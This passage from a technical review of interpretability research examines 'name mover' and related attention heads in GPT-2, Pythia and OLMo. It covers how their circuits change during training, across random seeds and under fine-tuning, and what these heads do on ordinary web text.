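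Consistency was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, it was 19–26% on IOI. An example's circuit has about 27 of the model's 272 heads and MLP blocks, so only five to seven of these components recurred in nearly every IOI example.

The main run ended with two alternative final stages, each using about 51 billion tokens of curated data and a falling learning rate. After these stages, IOI consistency was 7%, or about two components. The recurring components also became less important. In a version of the test with larger circuits, removing them had eliminated 50–70% more of the original IOI accuracy than removing random components, but this difference fell to 9–13% after the final stages. Both changes could have the same cause, because removing fewer components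 usually does less damage.

This doesn't contradict the finding that the algorithm in Pythia is stable. Li and Subramani compared examples within a checkpoint, not across checkpoints, and they didn't test what any OLMo head does. A model could keep the same steps while using different mover heads for different sentences. In GPT-2 small, for instance, Franco and colleagues found that the signals to head 9.9 depend on which name comes first.

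On four of the six tasks, OLMo's accuracy stayed near chance for most of the main run, so high consistency early in training doesn't mean that the model already has a well-defined method for every task. The circuits for those four tasks may have been consistent because the same few components affected almost any prediction. IOI is easier to interpret because the larger recurring circuit already mattered at 9 billion tokens.

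The later decline suggests that results from Pythia, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, may not hold for longer training. Most of the drop in OLMo happened between 76 and 399 billion tokens, so a study that stopped at 300 billion could have missed part of it. Newer models also commonly finish training on curated data. In OLMo, this changed the IOI circuit after its consistency had stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens.

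### Training the same model again

Researchers could retrain Pythia-160M on the same data with different random starting weights to test whether a head takes on the role that head 4.6 had and, if so, when and in which layer.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asked this about previous-token heads, which in the IOI circuit help induction heads locate the repeated name. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head, he measured the average attention from a token to the one just before it in English stories:

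R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous one. A head with R = 1 always attends to the previous token.

In every model, strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise and level off will be strongly correlated, so the shared timing is more informative than these figures. The heads' location varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not.

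Movers might follow the same pattern, but Trott didn't study them. Previous-token heads have a much simpler job, and their attention pattern is recognizable in any text. A mover has to copy what it attends to, and its attention depends on signals from earlier heads. Trott also measured only attention, so it isn't certain that the heads he found do anything useful with the previous token. Testing movers would require more checkpoints from later in training, because 12 of his 16 are from the first 1,000 steps, before name movers usually appear.

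Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in repeated training runs, whatever their function. They trained 26 types of GPT-style model from scratch, with 50 runs each for models of two, four or eight layers and five runs each for versions of GPT-2 small. For a head h in one run, they searched the same layer of every other run for the head with the most similar attention patterns. The stability of h is the average similarity of these best matches:

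S(h) = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, j)

where N is the number of runs, n stands for each of the other runs, j is a head in the same layer of run n, and s is the average cosine similarity of the two heads' attention over a set of prompts. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head that attends in exactly the same way.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing heads to match those in other layers raised stability only slightly. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model than their neighbors, so the differences between runs aren't limited to unimportant heads. Training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, made heads considerably more stable.

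If GPT-2 small is typical, this instability would affect inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8 of 12) more than name movers (layers 9 and 10), but Bali and colleagues didn't look for either type. Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes, so a name mover and a negative mover could match closely. Two heads that both attend mostly to the first token will match even if neither has much effect, so high similarity may be uninformative.

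Most of these models may also have stopped training too early to form name movers. The two- to eight-layer models trained on 2 billion tokens, the point at which name movers are only starting to appear in Pythia. The GPT-2 small versions trained on 9 billion, probably enough for movers to form, but there were only five runs of each. A direct test would be to run the IOI analysis on several seeds of Pythia-160M and check whether each one develops an early mover like head 4.6 and later replaces it.

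### Movers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of text. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences and traced the circuit again after up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). The model became far more confident, but its method stayed the same.

| Epochs | Logit difference of the full model | Logit difference of the new circuit | Part due to newly added heads |
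|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The added heads never account for more than about a fifth of the circuit's logit difference, and by epoch 25 they account for about 2%. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from heads already in the circuit. Name mover 9.9 attends less to the repeated name and promotes the correct name more strongly. The negative movers also get stronger, even though they work against the correct answer.

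Head 10.10 is a backup name mover in the original IOI circuit, but after three epochs of fine-tuning it behaves like a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rises from 0.4 to 1.8. In the original model, the same head is one of the main letter movers for acronyms. Fine-tuning may therefore have increased the use of an existing copying ability on IOI rather than created a new one.

Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on sentences with wrong endings. In one version, the repeated name was always the answer, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The movers and negative movers kept their opposing roles but switched to the repeated name, with head 9.9 promoting it and the negative movers lowering its score. The inhibition heads had almost no effect.

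In another version, the sentences ended with a random name that hadn't appeared before. After three epochs, in a sentence about John and Mary, the model still slightly preferred "Mary", with a logit of 21.70, to "Elizabeth", with 21.40. Chhabra and colleagues say the name movers completely lost their ability to copy the right name. They trace this to the inhibition heads, which had begun to steer the movers away from both names.

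That explanation suggests that the movers may have lost the signals that direct their attention rather than their ability to copy. The evidence comes from plots of attention against output, which can't separate the two, because a head that barely attends to a name will barely promote it even if its weights can still copy it. A copy score would settle the question because it doesn't depend on attention. If the score stayed high, it would also help explain why the movers recovered when Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged model on correct sentences, since the model would only have had to redirect the movers' attention, not relearn how to copy.

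Chhabra and colleagues also inserted attention patterns from the model fine-tuned on correct sentences into the original model, and the original model's performance improved. Better attention was therefore enough to produce part of the gain, even with the original output-value weights.

The same study found similar strengthening, damage and recovery in the greater-than circuit, but it examined each task separately. If GPT-2 small uses head 9.9 for both acronyms and IOI, fine-tuning it on wrong names could also make it worse at acronyms. The effect might be small if fine-tuning changes only the signals that direct the head's attention on IOI, and larger if it changes what the head copies.

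## What mover heads do outside the test prompts

Most of the evidence about name movers comes from prompts written for a particular task. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had characterized these heads across the full range of text in models' training data. A head that copies names in the IOI templates could behave differently in news articles or code.

The label "name mover" could mislead if the head also copies other words, copies names only under certain conditions (such as when one of two names has appeared twice), or also does something unrelated to copying. More than one of these can be true of the same head.

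### A head with several behaviors

Head 1.4 of the four-layer docstring model shows that a label based on one task can describe only part of what a head does. In the docstring circuit, it acts as a previous-token head at one position and as an induction head at another. A follow-up analysis covered about 5 million rows of its attention, from 5,000 prompts of web text and code in the model's training data. A row is the set of weights from one position to itself and all earlier ones.

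The researchers assigned a row to a behavior if that behavior accounted for at least 95% of it. Most often, the head attended to a few preceding tokens. The next most common were inactive rows, where attention went to markers for the start or end of a text, and rows that fit no category. For two tokens that start an indented line of code, about 87% of rows fit no category. In many of these, the head seemed to attend to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

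To check that these patterns affect predictions, the researchers wrote prompts for three behaviors. They replaced the head's attention at the relevant position with attention only to the start of the text.

| Behavior | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Average probability of the right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
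| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect. All three behaviors can therefore affect the model's output. But the researchers built the prompts to display these behaviors, so the figures don't measure how often each one affects the output in ordinary text.

In the docstring circuit, head 1.4 passes information to later heads and doesn't itself raise the score of the next word, so it is not a mover. A four-layer model also has few heads, so each one may have to do more. The result shows the risk of naming a head after one task, but it doesn't establish what movers do outside the test prompts.

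### Copy suppression on ordinary text

Researchers know much more about how one negative mover, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, behaves in general. McDougall and colleagues studied it on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the model's training data. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

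They first looked at the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the cases they sampled, the model was already predicting a word from earlier in the text, the head attended to that word, and the word was among the ten words whose scores the head lowered most.

McDougall and colleagues tested the description on general text using the ablation behind the copy suppression score, which removes everything the head does except copy suppression. In the example, it keeps only the part of the head's output that comes from "love" and makes "love" less likely. The ablation preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, measured against replacing the head's whole output with an average, which suggests that copy suppression is the head's main role. Keeping everything the head writes from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly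 preserved 95.2%. Keeping only the score-lowering part of its output, but from all tokens, preserved 81.1%.

The 76.9% comes from comparing the model's full probability distributions before and after the ablation, so changes to very unlikely words barely count. When McDougall and colleagues instead measured the absolute change in the model's error on the actual next word, the preserved share was only 45%.

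Head 10.7 had the highest score, but the ablation also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11. This may be because the ablation keeps the tokens the model is most likely to predict, and changes to those tokens dominate the measure. A score of 60% would therefore be weak evidence that a head suppresses copying.

The test also checks what the head does to a word better than it checks when the head attends to one, because it uses the head's real attention. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, they preserved 25% of the effect. Including related forms of a word and fitting two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

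### Adapting the test to name movers

A version of the test for name movers would keep the part of the head's output that raises the scores of the tokens it attends to. That change is simple, but the test also needs a rule for when the head copies. Head 10.7 attends to words the model is already predicting, and its query and key weights fit this rule for nearly the whole vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues found no such match for the name movers. Even in the most favorable comparison, a token's own key had a median rank of 561 out of about 50,000, which is far better than chance but too weak to single out one word.

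This is unsurprising, because on IOI the name movers' attention depends on signals from the inhibition heads, which indicate a position as well as a word. A rule for ordinary text would have to describe the signals that guide the heads in that text. Alternatively, researchers could keep the head's real attention and test only its output.

That simpler test could still show how the label might be wrong. Suppose a head retains 30% of its effect when we keep only its copying of names, and 70% when we keep its copying of all words. Then much of its copying involves words other than names, and the 30% still missing in the second case comes from something other than copying. Repeating the test on passages with and without a repeated name would show whether the copying depends on the repetition.

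McDougall and colleagues came close to this test when they modified their ablation to also keep the parts that raise a token's score and ran it on all heads in layers 9 to 11. But this version combines copying with suppression and doesn't separate names from other words. It also keeps only tokens the model is already inclined to predict, so it could miss cases where a mover is the first component to promote a word.

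A mover head that copies consistently will sometimes copy the wrong word and make the model's prediction worse. On ordinary text, most heads in layers 9 to 11 directly worsen more than a quarter of the model's predictions, even though they help on average.

### Prompts in which both names repeat

The pattern of repetition in IOI might limit the name movers. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on the usual example by inserting "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Both names now appear twice, so a method that rules out every repeated name leaves no answer. In another version, the extra sentence "Mary sat on a bench" brings the correct name to three mentions.

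GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" in both versions, though less strongly. The table shows the logit difference on 200 prompts of each type.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original IOI circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the full model on the altered prompts, but this is an artifact of how researchers test circuits. The circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary", because ordinary IOI sentences don't contain one. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, which removes the evidence that "Mary" repeats and makes the task easier.

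Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the second mention of the wrong name. It is clearest in inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, this head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary".

They repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out what the full model does. The original name movers again had the largest direct effects, and no other head had a large enough effect to count as a new name mover. The inhibition heads also stayed the same, but the circuit needed 10 connections beyond the original 110 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. With these, it kept 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference.

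This is good evidence that the name movers don't depend on the sentence repeating only one name. The failure to find new movers is more informative than the reported 100% overlap in heads, because Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one.

The weaker performance probably arises because the heads that detect repetition now mark both names, so part of the inhibition signal steers the movers away from "Mary". Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to "John", which may explain why the model usually gets the answer right. The model also does better when the correct name comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 responds mainly to whichever name comes first.

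Dependence on the word "and" seems more restrictive. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the position signal on IOI mostly indicates whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra text but kept the name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Five other replacements for "and" left between 29% and 68%.

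The experiment suggests that the guidance for the name movers on IOI relies partly on a phrase like "John and Mary". In text without such a phrase, the movers would need other guidance, even if they could still copy just as well. The experiment changed the signal from two layers, so it doesn't show how well GPT-2 small would handle a whole sentence with "alongside".

### Features on web text

Kissane and colleagues also surveyed what every head in GPT-2 small does on web text. They trained a sparse autoencoder to approximate each attention layer's output as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction that ideally corresponds to one recognizable kind of context or prediction.

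They trained the autoencoders on the heads' outputs before the model combines them, so a feature's direction consists of 12 slices, one for each head in the layer. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is

h(i, k) = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

where dᵢₖ is the slice for head k, ‖dᵢₖ‖ is its length, and the sum covers all 12 heads. A share near 1 means that the head writes the feature almost alone.

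In the later layers, Kissane and colleagues found features that strongly raise the score of a particular name and draw on earlier mentions of it. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 had the largest shares of these features. The features were fairly common in a small random sample, so the researchers suggested that copying names might be a surprisingly large part of what late attention layers do. This is the best evidence that both heads copy names outside the IOI templates.

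The researchers then inspected the ten features with the largest shares for each of the model's 144 heads. For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions, and the features of four more fell into two clear groups. The other 118 heads, or 82%, appeared to do several different things. The researchers describe head 9.9 as copying, "usually names, with some induction". Induction also involves copying an earlier word, so this description fits a mover head that handles mostly names but isn't limited to them.

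Five of the eight backup heads from the IOI circuit appear in their published descriptions, and names don't feature in any of them:

| Head | Role on IOI | Main features on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually names, with some induction |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Specific concepts, such as what is happening to time |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical and spatial properties, such as "up" or "hard" |
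| 10.2 | Backup name mover | Copying digits and completing web addresses |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Capital-letter completions, with some tracking of context |

Head 10.10 is also one of the main letter movers in the acronym task. Kissane and colleagues didn't use acronym prompts, so their description is separate evidence that this head mainly handles capital letters and only incidentally serves as a backup for names. However, they may be describing a different behavior, because "capital-letter completions" could also mean finishing a word after its first letter.

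Head 10.2 is the clearest case of a head whose label describes only part of what it does. Kissane and colleagues built one set of prompts that required copying a digit, as when "Image 2/8" earlier in a text makes "8" likely after "Image 5/". Another set required continuing a web address with plausible characters, which isn't copying. They removed each head in layer 10 in turn, and removing 10.2 increased the model's error most on both sets. Removing a head that mattered for almost any text could also produce this result, so a task that didn't need 10.2 would have been a useful control.

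This survey is better evidence that a head has several roles than that it has only one. Each autoencoder for layers 9 and 10 has 24,576 features, and the researchers judged ten per head by eye. They chose features that depend mostly on a single head, which leaves out anything that several heads write together.

The autoencoders are least reliable in layers 9 to 11, where the movers are. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the real outputs of these layers with the autoencoders' approximations, the logit difference on IOI increased, but the model's overall predictions changed considerably. They suspect that these layers contain a separate feature for each of many names, and that individual names are too rare for the autoencoders to learn all of these features. The survey could therefore underestimate how many names the movers copy.

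### Departures from average attention

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how a head usually behaves for each pair of tokens, then looks for departures from that average. This method doesn't require researchers to guess the head's role in advance.

Let W(s, t) be the average attention that token s gives to token t when t is present. If each token appears only once in a text X, the predicted attention is

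Â(s, t) = W(s, t) / Σᵤ W(s, u)

where the sum covers every token u in X. The method combines these weights with the average information that the head reads from each token, which gives a predicted output. The difference between the real and predicted outputs is the mean-field deviation. It can arise because the head attends to unusual places or because the surrounding text has changed the information at the places it attends to.

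A name mover's attention on IOI should differ greatly from a prediction based on its average attention in ordinary text. Suppose a head gives "John" and "Mary" the same average attention from the word "to". Those averages can't be used to tell which name is the right answer in a particular sentence. The head attends mostly to "Mary" when John gives the drink and mostly to "John" when Mary does, so its attention must differ from the prediction in at least one of the two cases.

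Adler and colleagues found larger deviations on prompts that require more information from the context. The heads with the largest average deviations included some that earlier work had linked to learning from the prompt, and others that track position or content. They also replaced all the attention heads in three Pythia models with their averages. This didn't affect the models' error early in training, but began to around the time induction heads formed. Name movers appear at about that time or somewhat later, which makes sense for heads that depend on context.

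A high deviation on ordinary text would show that a name mover responds to context well beyond IOI, but it wouldn't show that the head copies. Inhibition heads and negative movers should also deviate on IOI, because their attention depends on which name repeats. The method would be more useful for finding the passages where a mover departs most from its average, which researchers could then test for copying. Researchers would need separate averages for names, because Adler and colleagues tracked only the 1,000 most frequent tokens in their tests of average behavior and grouped the rest together.

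### Which label fits

The label "name mover on IOI" is accurate for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. It is the safest label for 10.0 because there is little evidence from other text about that head specifically. For 9.6, the features on web text justify dropping "on IOI".

"Mover head" is the better label for head 9.9, which copies names on IOI and in web text and helps predict the letters of acronyms. It also suits heads 15.14 and 16.15 in GPT-2 medium, which copy names and colors. The term doesn't imply that a head copies every kind of word or that it only copies.

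Calling a head a "general copying head" is a stronger claim, because it requires that the head's weights copy most of the vocabulary and that copying accounts for most of the head's effect on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues tested the equivalent claims about suppression for head 10.7. The label isn't yet justified for 9.9, because the copy score covers only names and the evidence from web text comes from a small sample of features.
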